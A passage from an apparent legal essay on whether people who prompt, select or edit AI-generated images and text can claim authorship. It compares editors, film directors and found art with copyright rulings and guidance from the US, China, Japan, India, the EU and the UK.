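The two companies settled in February 2014. Cooke, in *Ministry Of Sound settles with Spotify* (2014), was disappointed, having hoped to learn whether copyright exists in lists of records. Silicon Republic's *Spotify and Ministry of Sound reach out of court settlement over playlists* reports that the label had wanted Spotify to block the copies permanently. It seems to have got much less. The terms were confidential, but Dancing Astronaut's *Spotify and Ministry Of Sound settle streaming dispute* (2014) repeats a Guardian report that Spotify would remove the playlists from its search results and stop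 new users from following them. Anyone could still rebuild an album's running order for personal use.

Even if the label had won completely, it would have gained rights only in the list, not in any of the tracks. A DJ who plays a single record, however well chosen, would not be considered its writer. The comparison with DJs therefore helps someone who arranges sixty images, but not someone like Jason Allen, who wants to own a single image.

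### Editors

In 1980 Raymond Carver gave a collection of stories to Gordon Lish, his editor at Knopf. Lish cut it by more than half, changed titles and rewrote endings. One story, in which a baker comforts the parents of a dead boy, lost about three-quarters of its length and ended with the boy still in hospital. Carver was so distressed by the edits that he wrote to Lish begging him to stop publication. Knopf published the book anyway in 1981 as *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love*, with only Carver's name on the cover, and critics admired a spare style that owed a great deal to Lish. Carver's own version appeared in 2009, long after his death, as *Beginners*.

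Maxwell Perkins, an editor at Scribner's, had a similar influence on Thomas Wolfe. He got Wolfe to cut tens of thousands of words from *Look Homeward, Angel* (1929). He then helped Wolfe turn an enormous manuscript into *Of Time and the River* (1935), and sent it to the printer while Wolfe still wanted to add to it. Wolfe dedicated the book to him. In 1936 the critic Bernard DeVoto wrote that Wolfe depended on Perkins and Scribner's to give his novels their shape. This hurt Wolfe badly, and he soon left for another publisher.

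Neither editor got an author's credit. Editors customarily get a line in the acknowledgements, occasionally a dedication, and often nothing. They probably would not have been co-authors under American law, because courts ask whether both people meant to share authorship, and everyone presented these books as the work of one writer. Lish might have had a claim to the new endings themselves, but an employee's writing normally belongs to the employer.

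Someone who cuts a generated story as severely as Lish cut Carver's is doing much the same work, except that there is no other writer to credit. The cuts might qualify for a thin copyright. Elisa Shupe's registration covered her selection and arrangement of generated text, and deciding which half of a story's sentences to keep is also a selection. But the person still did not write the sentences that remain, just as Lish did not write most of the sentences that remain in Carver's 1981 book.

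Carver could also object to his editor's changes, though his objections had little effect. A user who cuts AI-generated text faces no such objections, so the user always makes the final decision.

### Directors and dramaturgs

When American courts decide who authored a film or play, they give great weight to who had the final say over the work. They also use other tests, and they have disagreed about how to apply this one.

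Alexander Lindsay directed a documentary about the wreck of the Titanic without diving to it. He said he had planned the lighting and camera angles for the operators who filmed underwater and checked their footage at the end of each day. In *Lindsay v. R.M.S. Titanic* (1999), a federal judge in New York held that such a director may be an author if he controlled the filming so closely that the film duplicates his conception of it.

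Judges use other tests when two people claim the same work. Jonathan Larson hired a drama professor, Lynn Thomson, as dramaturg (an adviser on script and structure) for his musical *Rent*. He died just after the final dress rehearsal, and when the show became a Broadway hit, she sued his estate, claiming to be a co-author. In *Thomson v. Larson* (1998), the federal appeals court in New York asked whether both had intended to be joint authors. It ruled against Thomson because Larson had made the decisions and signed contracts as sole author, and she had agreed to be credited as dramaturg.

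Jefri Aalmuhammed joined the production of Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X* to help Denzel Washington prepare for the title role. By his account, he also rewrote dialogue, created at least two scenes, directed actors and edited parts of the film. He was listed far down in the credits as "Islamic Technical Consultant". In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), Judge Kleinfeld accepted that, if Aalmuhammed's evidence was true, some of this writing could have had its own copyright, but held that he was not an author of the film.

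Kleinfeld reasoned that the telephone directory case sets only the minimum creativity a work needs for copyright. If that minimum also made someone an author of a film, the casting director, the costumer and the hairstylist would all qualify. He therefore took the test for an author from the Oscar Wilde case and looked for the person who superintended the whole work.

He listed three factors for deciding whether people are joint authors:

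- whether each of them exercised control over the work;
- whether they showed outwardly that they meant to be co-authors;
- whether the work's appeal to its audience depends on both contributions, in shares that nobody can measure.

Kleinfeld thought control would often matter most, and Lee was free to accept or ignore everything Aalmuhammed suggested. Kleinfeld also worried that a looser test would discourage artists from asking for advice, since any adviser might later claim a share.

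The Copyright Alliance's *Movie Copyright Cases Filmmakers Should Know* describes Lee as the mastermind who had the final say over what went into the film. Lee was credited as director but did not own the copyright, because Warner Brothers had made him sign a contract under which the company counted as the legal author.

A director without such a contract does not necessarily do better. Alex Merkin directed the short film *Heads Up* and was the only member of the cast and crew who had not signed away his rights. In *16 Casa Duse v. Merkin* (2015), the appeals court in New York accepted that he had made many of the creative decisions. But it held that a director's contribution to a film is not a separate work with its own copyright, and that the film's author was whoever had the most authority over it. That was the production company, which had bought the screenplay, hired the cast and crew,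 and made the agreements with other parties.

These decisions seem to help Allen, who had more authority over his picture than Lee had over *Malcolm X*. But the courts used authority mainly to rank people who had all contributed to the same film or play. The right to approve a work supports a claim of authorship less strongly when the claimant has contributed little else. Ginsburg and Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines*, cite *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990), in which a producer ordered a fifteen-second animation of a flight over Japan. He supplied a map, reviewed the sequence, suggested changes and had the right to approve the result. The court held that the animator, who had not always taken the producer's suggestions, was the sole author.

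Film companies also acquire rights from the people who make the parts of a film. For example, a camera operator can sign a contract that makes the company the legal author of the footage. An AI generator has no authorship to transfer. The companies that run generators commonly assign users whatever rights they have in an output, but they may have none.

### Found objects

In 1917 Marcel Duchamp signed a porcelain urinal "R. Mutt", called it *Fountain* and submitted it to an exhibition in New York, whose organisers did not display it. An unsigned editorial in a small magazine argued that it did not matter whether Mutt had made the object with his own hands, because he had chosen it and "created a new thought for that object". Duchamp called works of this kind readymades.

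Museums credit *Fountain* to Duchamp, not to the urinal's manufacturer, so choosing one finished object was enough for full credit as an artist. Copyright law gives that choice hardly any protection, and anyone else may put a urinal on a pedestal. Ginsburg and Budiardjo argue that Duchamp may have created the context but did not create the urinal, so a copyright based on his choice would effectively give him rights in an idea.

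Even as an argument about credit, the comparison with Duchamp fits only some people who use generators. Duchamp's audience could see that he had not made the urinal, and his choice of it was the point of the work. Someone who exhibits a generator's strangest mistake under a good title could claim the same kind of credit. But Allen's opera scene presumably won its prize for how it looked, and its look came mostly from Midjourney.

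The legal scholar Alan Durham imagines a case closer to Allen's. An artist notices a pattern on the floor of a hardware shop where customers have dripped paint for generations, so she buys that section and hangs it in her gallery. Durham thinks she might have a copyright claim, since her choice expresses her taste and gives the public something it would have overlooked.

Ginsburg and Budiardjo reply that a court must first find that the person claiming authorship executed the work, and that the benefit to the public cannot substitute for that finding. They give the example of a police officer who searches thousands of security camera frames for a good likeness of a suspect. If choosing were enough, the officer would become the author of the chosen frame. At most, an officer who picked several frames might have a copyright in the set.

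### Conception and execution

These answers follow from Ginsburg and Budiardjo's general account of authorship, in which an author conceives a work and controls its execution. Conceiving a work means forming a creative plan for it, which takes more than a general idea. Executing it means giving the plan a physical form. The author can leave the execution to assistants, as long as the assistants stay within their instructions and the author constrains both how they work and what they produce.

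In *The Little Prince*, a boy orders a stranded airman to draw him a sheep. The airman is the author of the drawing because the boy supplied only an idea. If the boy had described the length and curl of the fleece, the roundness of the body and the shape of the eyes and mouth, he might have shared the authorship. He would have been the sole author only if the airman had made no expressive choices.

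The sculptor Alexander Calder gave his welders much more to work from. He supplied sketches of his huge metal sculptures, and the welders worked out how to build them and redid anything he disliked. The finished sculptures are Calder's work. Like Allen, he repeatedly rejected results, but he was comparing them with a design he had already drawn.

The plan does not have to predict the result. A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera in the jungle on a timer is the author of whatever it records, even if they never look at the pictures, because the plan consists of choosing the camera, the lens, the place and the intervals.

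Approval therefore plays a small part in Ginsburg and Budiardjo's account. It can confirm that an assistant followed instructions, but it doesn't make someone an author if they lacked control over how the work was made. An author who rejects a work is still its author. The artist Harold Cohen built a painting program called AARON, left it running overnight and decided in the morning which of its 150 or so pictures to print. Ginsburg and Budiardjo consider him the author of all of them, including the ones he rejected, because he designed the process that made them.

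On this account, the owner of the hourly poems would be the author of all of them or none, including the ones they deleted. If they designed and trained the generator themselves, as Cohen did with AARON, they might be the author of all the poems. If they rent a commercial generator and give it a one-line prompt, they are probably the author of none. Stephen Thaler, who built his own machine, might also have had a good claim to authorship.

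### A generator's user

The article appeared in 2019, before the public had image generators like Midjourney. It sorts machines by how much they leave to the user. With an ordinary tool, such as a camera or a word processor, the user is the author. When the user only presses a button or chooses from a short menu, the designer is the author, because the designer could have anticipated every choice. JukeDeck, a music program whose users picked settings such as genre and tempo, is in this second group.

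Other machines, such as modern image generators, depend on contributions that their designers could not have anticipated. Nobody at Midjourney could have foreseen a request for Victorian opera singers in space helmets, so the company is not the author of Allen's image. Allen is the author if he controlled how the machine carried out his plan, and otherwise the image has no author.

A person who pastes an article into Google Translate decides what the program translates but has no influence on how, and the same is largely true of a person who types a prompt. The music service Pandora lets listeners name a song they like and then approve or reject the tracks it suggests. Ginsburg and Budiardjo regard the resulting playlists as authorless, although they may look just like compilations that copyright protects. A user who only filters AI outputs is in much the same position as those listeners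 and, by the same reasoning, probably isn't an author.

Asking for repeated changes does little to make someone an author either. If the boy in *The Little Prince* kept sending back the airman's drawings of a sheep, he might become the airman's collaborator, because the two would be influencing each other's work. Jason Allen did not collaborate with Midjourney's programmers in this way, because they never heard his complaints.

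Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, cites Ginsburg and Budiardjo among scholars who think prompting can involve enough creative control for authorship. That is hard to reconcile with what they wrote about users who merely assign a task. Elmahjub's own objection is close to theirs: he argues that a prompt is only the initial condition of a random process, so giving its writer the copyright mistakes influence for authorship. Tushnet (2018), in *Jane C. Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, Authors and*, would probably find works authorless more readily than Ginsburg and Budiardjo do.

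Some users would pass the test, such as someone who dictates a sentence to a chatbot. Kent Keirsey also controlled part of the execution when he placed the pieces of his cheese picture. Someone who draws a detailed sketch for a generator to finish resembles Calder, if the generator follows the sketch.

The account is hard to apply when deciding what to make is hard to separate from deciding how to make it. Patrick Tresset built a robot called Paul, which photographs a sitter and draws a portrait in Tresset's untidy style. Ginsburg and Budiardjo conclude that the operator is the author, because the operator poses the sitter for the robot's camera. If the operator uploaded a photograph instead, the drawing might have no author. But the robot would draw the same way, and the operator might have posed the sitter for that photograph too. By Ginsburg and Budiardjo's reasoning, Ankit Sahni would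 have had a better claim to his Van Gogh sunset if the app had taken the photograph while he held the phone.

Ginsburg and Budiardjo's treatment of repeated requests has a similar problem. They compare the user to the reader of a choose-your-own-adventure book, who can reach only the endings its writer put there. This fits JukeDeck well, but they apply it to machines that they define as ones whose designers could not have anticipated what the user would contribute. A user who can ask for anything in ordinary language is not limited to options the designers wrote. Ginsburg and Budiardjo could still say that the user controls only the requests, and their conclusion about Allen does not depend on the comparison.

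### The only human candidate

All of these choosers worked with things other people had made. The tracks in a DJ's set have artists, Carver wrote the stories that Lish cut, and somebody designed Duchamp's urinal. An AI output may have no such maker. Millions of people made the works that trained the model, but usually nobody can say which of them influenced a particular wave or sentence. If the output has a human author at all, it is most likely the chooser, which may seem to strengthen the chooser's claim.

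The absence of another human author removes some obstacles. Kleinfeld wanted to protect the real author of a work from helpers who might claim a share, and a generator's user poses no such threat. A DJ needs permission for every track and an editor needs the writer's cooperation, but the user usually needs neither. If the user has a right in some edits or an arrangement, they do not have to share it.

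But a user doesn't contribute more just because no one else can claim authorship. Ginsburg and Budiardjo imagine a person who asks a poet for a poem about the moon in iambic pentameter. The poet is the sole author because the request contains no expression, and it still contains none if the person makes it to an algorithm instead. They also discuss the artist Agnieszka Kurant, who gave coloured crystals to termites and exhibited the mounds they built. No other human has a claim to the mounds' shapes, yet Ginsburg and Budiardjo think the mounds most likely have no author.

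In *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, Motoarcă gives a different argument against awarding the copyright to the nearest human. Motoarcă reads the courts' own tests as implying that, if anyone is entitled to the copyright, the AI is. American courts will not accept that after Thaler's case, and Motoarcă would leave AI-generated works in the public domain for now anyway. Still, the argument reveals a weakness in choosing an author by elimination, because the law excludes the generator for not being human, which does not show whether the user supplied the expression.

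The chooser's claim also competes with the public's interest, because anyone may copy an image that nobody owns and would lose that freedom if the chooser held the copyright. The court in the dispute over *Rent* had to consider both Larson's and Thomson's claims, but a court deciding Allen's case can conclude that the image has no author.

That the chooser is the only human candidate matters more for credit than for control over copying. Naming the chooser does not stop anyone from copying the picture, and readers may reasonably want to know who decided to publish it. But the name can mislead if it appears alone. People understand "mixed by" because the artists' names are printed beside the tracks. A single name under a generated picture suggests that the person drew it. "Selected by" would be more accurate for someone who only chose it.

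## How other countries judge the person's contribution

The US Copyright Office gives little weight to the argument that a generator's user must be the author because nobody else could be. But a Beijing court used a version of this argument in 2023 to give a user copyright in an image.

Countries can judge the person's contribution differently because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, doesn't define "author". Elmahjub argues that the treaty implies a human author, since it bases the length of protection on the author's life, but it doesn't specify how much that person must contribute. Each country also applies its own law to copying within its borders, so the same picture can be protected by copyright in China but not in the United States.

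### Four attempts at a portrait

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), three judges of the Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the author of a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li had generated the picture, a portrait of a young woman at dusk in the style of a photograph, on 24 February 2023 and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. Within a week, a blogger named Liu had put it above a poem about love in March, without the watermark that Xiaohongshu adds to downloads. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

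Li showed the court a video that repeated the process of making the picture. Li picked two free models, one for realistic portraits and an add-on for traditional Chinese dress. Li then typed a list of what the picture should contain, including golden-hour light, film grain and reddish-brown plaits, and a much longer list of what it should avoid, such as bad hands and missing fingers. The settings included 33 steps, a height of 768 pixels and the seed 2692150200. After the generator produced the first image, Li changed the strength of the add-on model for the second and lowered the seed by one for the third. For the fourth, which is the picture in the case, Li added a few words about mood, pose and looking at the camera.

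Li's four attempts are very few compared with Jason Allen's 624. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* (2024) counts over 150 prompts, but these seem to be the separate words and phrases in Li's lists. The judges recorded that Li had copied almost the whole list of things to avoid from a forum post, but they did not discuss it.

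Chinese law protects "intellectual achievements" that are original. The judges found intellectual input in everything Li did from the first idea to the final choice: designing the figure, choosing the prompts and their order, setting the parameters, and selecting the picture that met Li's expectations. To assess originality, they looked for Li's personal expression. They accepted that Stable Diffusion had "drawn" nearly all the lines and colours, and the U.S. Copyright Office cites much the same fact against Allen. In the judges' view, Li had still designed the figure through the prompts, set the layout through the parameters, and exercised taste by adjusting both after seeing the first result. They added that, in general, a picture expresses its user more when the request differs from other people's and describes the elements and composition more specifically.

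The judges also had to rule out a "mechanical" result, meaning one that anybody would get by following the same procedure. Li changed some prompts and settings during the trial and got different pictures, which the judges took as evidence that the portrait was not mechanical. This proves little, because lowering the seed, a ten-digit number, by one also gives a different picture, and that change expresses nothing.

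The judges considered the comparison with a client who commissions a painting, and agreed that the painter is generally the creator. But they wrote that a painter has a will of their own and puts their own choices into the picture, while a generator has no free will and is not a legal person. On this reasoning, the user is the only possible creator and the generator is a tool. Ruling out the generator as a creator does not show that the user supplied the expression, however. Policy may have mattered more to the outcome. The judges compared generators with phone cameras, which also require less of their users than older equipment did, and said that copyright should encourage people to create with the newest tools.

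The court ordered Liu to pay Li 500 yuan (about $70), the statutory minimum, and to post an apology online for at least 24 hours. Liu was liable partly for removing the watermark, because Chinese copyright law gives authors a right to have their names on their works. The watermark showed only a user number that Xiaohongshu had assigned, but Li chose to treat it as a signature and the judges did not object. They also wrote that Li had to tell the public about the use of AI, and that the tag "AI illustration" was enough.

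### A half heart, three chairs and a cat pendant

Lin, the plaintiff in the next case over an image, used Midjourney to generate a picture of half a heart floating on water in front of a city, with its reflection completing the shape. Lin then refined the picture in Photoshop and registered the copyright. A maker of inflatable models and a property company posted close copies online and built a physical half heart at one of the property company's sites. According to *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the People's Court in Changshu ordered them to pay Lin 10,000 yuan in total for the images. The court awarded nothing for the installation, because half a heart on water is an idea and many earlier works had used it.

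The Changshu court began with Midjourney's user agreement, which gives users the rights in their outputs with very few exceptions. This is an odd starting point, because a company cannot transfer a copyright that does not exist. The rest of the reasoning resembles *Li v. Liu*. The court found that the prompt and the later changes reflected Lin's own choices, so the final image was an original work of fine art.

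A designer named Feng lost in the same month that Changshu announced Lin's win. She had asked Midjourney for a children's chair with a jelly texture, shaped like a cute pink butterfly, and posted the results on Xiaohongshu together with her prompt, hoping to interest a manufacturer. Talks with one group failed. The group then generated similar designs from her published prompt, modified them over several rounds and sold the chairs. As Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) explains, the People's Court in Zhangjiagang dismissed her claim for 200,000 yuan on 19 March 2025. She could not regenerate her three images even with almost identical prompts, and the court took the differences as a sign that the designs were not really hers. It held that the prompts had no copyright either, according to China Law Insight. (Accounts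 differ on what happened next. Technology's Legal Edge says an appeal failed, while Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* says nobody appealed. The ruling is final either way.)

Variation between the generated pictures counted against Feng, although it had counted in Li's favour. The two rulings can be roughly reconciled, because Li got different pictures by changing the inputs, which suggests that the inputs matter, while Feng got different pictures from nearly the same inputs, which shows that something else matters too. But both things are true of most image generators. Li's practical advantage was having the seed, which makes an image reproducible but doesn't let the user control what it will look like. Being able to reproduce an image is good evidence of what a person did to get it, but much weaker evidence that the person authored it.

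The Beijing Internet Court became stricter about evidence. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* describes a claim by Zhou, who said a former business partner, a company, had used Zhou's AI image of a crystal cat pendant in its promotions. The company replied that both sides had worked on the prompts and materials. Zhou had no records from when the image was made, and recreated it during the lawsuit using a software function that generates descriptive words for a picture. The court found this insufficient and ruled for the company. It publicised the decision in September 2025, after an appeal had failed. People who claim copyright in such images now have to explain, with supporting evidence, their creative thinking, what they typed, and how they selected and changed the outputs.

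Li had also made a video after the fact, but it went from the prompts and seed to the picture, whereas Zhou's reconstruction worked back from the finished picture to words that might describe it. Judge Wang Yanjie, commenting on Zhou's case, said generating an image takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts need to look closely at what each user did. Wang advised creators to keep detailed records, including sketches and notes of what they selected and modified.

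### What separated the winners from the losers

Technology's Legal Edge argues that the Changshu, Zhangjiagang and first Beijing rulings all required the final image to contain enough original human input. Li and Lin won after refining their images over several rounds, while Feng lost after claiming the first outputs of a single prompt. Zhou may have contributed as much as Li but could not prove it.

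This explanation fits, though the facts of the two cases differ less than their results. Li made three adjustments after the first image, one of them to the seed, and the judgment mentions no retouching. Feng's prompt specified the object, its shape, colour and texture, and the background. If she had saved her seed, added a line about the wings and run the prompt again, a Beijing judge might well have ruled in her favour.

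Selection did not decide any of these cases, and none of the rulings gives copyright to someone who typed one prompt, looked at a hundred results and kept the best. The judges counted Li's final choice as intellectual input, but Li had made one image at a time and kept the fourth. In Zhou's case, the court asked for evidence of selection as part of a longer process that also included prompts and modifications.

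Allen rewrote his prompt hundreds of times in response to the results, and Chinese courts have granted copyright for that kind of work. But he refuses to reveal his exact prompts, so after Zhou's case he would probably lose a lawsuit in China.

A criminal court in Guangzhou has also treated AI-made short dramas as original. It gave two people suspended eight-month prison sentences for recording and reselling more than 1,700 works, according to Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying*. The makers had supplied scripts and plot outlines as well as prompts. A script written by a person is an ordinary literary work, so the verdict is weak evidence of how far prompts alone count as a person's contribution.

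None of these decisions binds courts across China. SLW points out that even the "typical cases" that Chinese courts publish as examples only guide other judges. In September 2026, MLex's *Chinese court sets layered originality test for AI copyright protection* (2026) reported another court's attempt at a more structured test and called the question unsettled. Five days later, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes but left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright at all. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court acknowledged significant disagreement during drafting and wanted judges to gain more experience first.

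### Japan's guidance on attempts and selection

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, has addressed selection more directly than the Chinese courts. Its 2024 guidance is not legally binding, as The Tokyo Ticker (2026), in *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright*, notes. It says that copyright normally covers the parts a person creatively adds to an output or edits, and that everything else depends on the person's creative contribution in the particular case. The agency takes the possible contributions separately:

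- **Prompts:** detailed instructions that describe creative expression make authorship more likely. Instructions that only convey ideas do not, even if they are long.
- **Number of attempts:** this does not matter by itself. Someone who checks each output and revises the instructions in response may qualify as an author.
- **Selection:** choosing from several outputs does not make someone an author by itself either. The agency adds a qualification, because some activities that the law already treats as creative consist largely of choosing.

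Under this guidance, the number of prompts Allen used, 624, would not support his claim to authorship, but the changes he made between prompts might. Someone who ran a single prompt 624 times and picked a favourite could rely on little except the agency's vague qualification about selection.

In November 2025, police in Chiba, east of Tokyo, referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors on suspicion of using another man's AI image without permission on the cover of a book he was selling. The image's maker said he had used Stable Diffusion and entered more than 20,000 prompts. The police treated the image as a copyrighted work, reportedly for the first time in Japan in a case of this kind.

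The police referral does not establish that the image has copyright, because it only passes the file to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges. The 20,000 prompts attracted attention, but under the guidance, the number of prompts does not count by itself. A court would need to know what the prompts described and how the maker changed them in response to the results.

### India and the person who "causes" the work

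Stephen Thaler also applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" in India, this time naming an AI system called DABUS as the author and himself as the owner. The Indian Copyright Office regarded Thaler himself as the person who caused the picture to be created, Thyagarajan reported on 31 August 2026 in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*. The American appeals court had declined to consider that question. The Indian office refused the application because Thaler would not change it to name himself as author.

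The decision depends on section 2(d)(vi) of India's Copyright Act, which defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler argued that DABUS had produced the picture without a prompt or any human intervention at the time. He also compared it with companies and Hindu idols, which can be legal persons in India. Registrar Unnat Pandit answered that DABUS had no such status. Thaler, not DABUS, had designed the system's architecture, chosen how to train it and supplied its inputs, and he had trained it on photographs he had taken. Pandit concluded that the law recognises the "mastermind" behind a work, however autonomous the tool is.

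Pandit also said that a work produced with AI could be original, which seems to leave room for ordinary users, but most of the reasons for calling Thaler the mastermind do not apply to them. A person who types "a lighthouse in a storm" into a commercial generator did not design or train it, but did cause the picture to exist, in the everyday sense. The company behind the generator did not know about the picture. The user therefore looks like a better candidate than the company under the statute, though a single order about a man who built his own system does not settle the question.

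Originality is a separate condition, which India's Supreme Court said requires skill and judgment with a minimum of creativity in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*, a 2008 case about edited law reports. The court protected the editors' division of judgments into paragraphs and some of their notes, but not routine corrections. Under this test, someone who restructures a generated article would have a stronger claim than someone who fixes its spelling. It is unclear how the test applies to a person who only picks one output.

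### Free and creative choices in the European Union

The test in EU law is whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation. The EU's Court of Justice, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Originality in the Age of AI*, says the work must reflect its author's personality "as an expression of his free and creative choices". A choice is not free in this sense if technical requirements or rules dictate it.

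The test developed from a case about Infopaq, a Danish company that scanned newspaper articles and printed eleven-word extracts for its customers. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that single words are not protected, but that a writer can show originality through the choice, sequence and combination of words. Even an eleven-word extract might be protected if it expresses the writer's own intellectual creation.

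In 2011 the court applied the test to portraits by the Austrian photographer Eva-Maria Painer. It said a photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting before taking the picture, and the framing, angle and atmosphere while taking it. Afterwards, "when selecting the snapshot", the photographer can choose how to develop it or use software on it.

In that last stage, which a user of an AI generator could cite because it mentions selection, the court describes a choice of how to develop the picture. By then, the photographer has already made the choices of the first two stages. Someone who only picks one of four outputs has made none of those earlier choices and has not changed the result.

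Picking one of the four lighthouse images is a free choice, because no rule or technical constraint dictates it, but whether it is creative is harder to say. Wolters Kluwer argues that free and creative choices have to be visible in the finished work. Someone looking at the chosen image cannot see the three rejected ones or why the person preferred it. In a calendar of twelve lighthouses, by contrast, the person's taste may show in how the pictures go together. The reasoning about Infopaq supports the same distinction, since a writer achieves originality by combining many words, and nobody gains a right to a single word by choosing it well.

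The prompt might support a user's claim to authorship more than selecting an output does. If someone describes an unusual composition in detail and the output follows the description, those choices are visible in the picture. The EU's Court of Justice has never required an author to make everything by hand. A person who asks only for a lighthouse in a storm cannot make this argument. Long hours of work would not fix that, because the court held in *Football Dataco*, a 2012 case about football fixture lists, that labour and skill do not justify protection by themselves.

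Music is partly an exception. According to Wolters Kluwer, the EU has related rights that do not require originality, and these protect AI-generated music as a sound recording. On that view, a person who generates fifty songs and releases one could stop others from copying the recording, even if that person is not the song's author.

### Prague, Munich and Genoa

National courts in the EU have to apply this test to actual outputs. In 2023, the Municipal Court in Prague heard a claim over a picture that the plaintiff made for a website with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The prompt asked for two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a law office in Prague, with only their hands visible. A law firm copied the picture onto its own site.

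The court ruled against the plaintiff because the generator could not be an author and the plaintiff had offered no proof of authorship beyond personal testimony. It added that a prompt might at most count as the theme or idea of a picture, which copyright does not protect. The finding on proof leaves open whether better evidence would have changed the outcome. Its view of prompts is closer to the American position, and would defeat most claims based on short prompts, however well the user documented the prompts.

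In February 2026 the local court in Munich refused copyright in three AI-generated logos. The court left open the possibility of authorship through prompting, but required that the user's creative choices dominate the result. It found that the user's instructions had left too much of the design to the generator. Creative choices are hard to show in a logo, because logos are simple and often combine standard symbols. The ruling comes from a lower court and does not bind other courts.

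Italy's Law 132 of 2025 inserted the word "human" into the copyright law's reference to works of the intellect. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the law now protects works made with AI tools only when they are "the result of the author's intellectual work". It does not define what counts as intellectual work. Riva, Ottolini and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, think authorship will depend on a person's choices in conceiving, selecting, prompting, arranging or refining the output. This list, which is the lawyers' interpretation rather than the wording of the statute, is broader than the U.S. Copyright Office would accept.

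An early ruling under the new wording concerned Italian Brainrot, a cast of AI-generated meme creatures with mock-Italian names. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* that one of them, Tung Tung Sahur, looks like a cartoon stick and took seven prompts to make. A French rights company and two creators, one from Indonesia and one from Brazil, asked a court in Genoa to stop the sale of trading cards, figures and sticker albums based on the characters.

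The judge refused on 6 November 2026. According to The Tokyo Ticker, the main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session for the lead character, with six prompts and a seventh whose result the user had discarded. The session lasted about 14 minutes, which the judge described as "only 15 minutes". The judge accepted that the session might have some value as circumstantial evidence, but did not think it pointed to a work of authorship. An unsigned list of characters and an unproven account of the creative process did not help the claimants' case. They had to pay about €8,059 towards the other side's legal fees.

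The remark about 15 minutes is the least persuasive part of the decision, since Kent Keirsey's American registration rested on ten minutes of edits. Six prompts may still be too few to show much creative control, depending on their content, but the poor evidence is a sounder reason for refusing an urgent order. Coraggio (2026) concludes in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI* that, in practice, creators must be able to prove their authorship. The decision is provisional, and the claimants can still argue unfair competition at a full trial.

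### The British rule on "necessary arrangements"

United Kingdom law could give copyright to a user who made no creative choice. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines a computer-generated work as one generated by a computer when there is no human author. Section 9(3) treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating such a work as its author. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year the work was made, compared with the author's life plus 70 years for most works.

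Under this rule, selection hardly matters. Someone who types "lighthouse" and accepts the first image has made the same kind of arrangements as someone who studies 2,496 images before choosing. The owner of the hourly poem generator might qualify by setting it up, even for poems it posted while the owner slept.

The company that runs the generator could also claim to have made the arrangements. In the leading case, *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, the High Court held in 2006 that a person playing an arcade pool game was not the author of the images on screen, because the player contributed no artistic skill. The author was the person who had designed the game's graphics and written its program. A user who can ask for any picture contributes more than a player moving a cue, and the company has no particular picture in mind, so the user probably has the stronger claim. However, no British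 court appears to have decided the question for a modern generator.

A more basic difficulty is that British law also requires artistic and literary works to be original. Under *Infopaq* and similar cases, courts now treat a work as original if it is the author's own intellectual creation. If a work has no human author, it is hard to see whose intellectual creation it could be. Either the originality requirement leaves section 9(3) without effect, or computer-generated works need a looser test that Parliament has not enacted.

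In the UK, the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated picture can own the copyright under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, but the Act's right to be identified as the author does not apply to such works. The Beijing Internet Court found that Li had both rights.

The British government asked in December 2024 whether to keep the provision, and said it would favour removing it unless there was evidence of a benefit. Elmahjub adds that officials were unsure whether the rule properly covers generative AI. In a March 2026 report, the government supported removal. Repeal needs legislation, which does not seem to have passed. Repeal would not affect people whose own creative choices make them authors under the ordinary rules.

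### One lighthouse under each test

Suppose the person with the lighthouse writes 50 successive prompts, chooses one image from the results and edits nothing. The U.S. Copyright Office would refuse to register that image. In other countries, whether the image counts as the person's work often depends on facts beyond the number of prompts, such as what the prompts described and whether the person kept them.

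| Place | Settled | Inference for the lighthouse picture |
|---|---|---|
| China | Some courts have protected images that users refined over several rounds, and the Beijing Internet Court requires proof of the process. The Supreme People's Court has left the general question open. | Probably protected if the prompts were specific and the person saved them. |
| Japan | Official guidance gives no weight to the number of attempts or to selection alone. It does not bind courts. | Possibly protected if the person revised detailed prompts after checking each result. |
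| India | An AI system cannot be the author. The author of a computer-generated work is the person who causes its creation. | The user is probably the author if the image is original, but the necessary contribution is unclear. |
| European Union | A work must express its author's free and creative choices. | The choice of one image is probably not enough. Prompts might be, if their creative details are visible in it. |
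| Czech Republic | One court refused protection for lack of proof and compared a prompt to an idea. | Probably not protected on a short, general prompt, even after 50 versions. |
| Germany | One local court refused protection for logos but left room for prompts that dominate the result. | Probably not protected unless the prompts fixed most of the design. |
| Italy | The statute requires the author's intellectual work. One provisional ruling found a reconstructed session of six prompts insufficient. | Uncertain. Dated records of 50 specific prompts would be much better evidence. |
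| United Kingdom | Section 9(3) names the person who made the necessary arrangements as author when there is no human author. | The user probably qualifies while the section remains in force, if the image can meet the originality test. |

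## Credit rules in publishing, film and music

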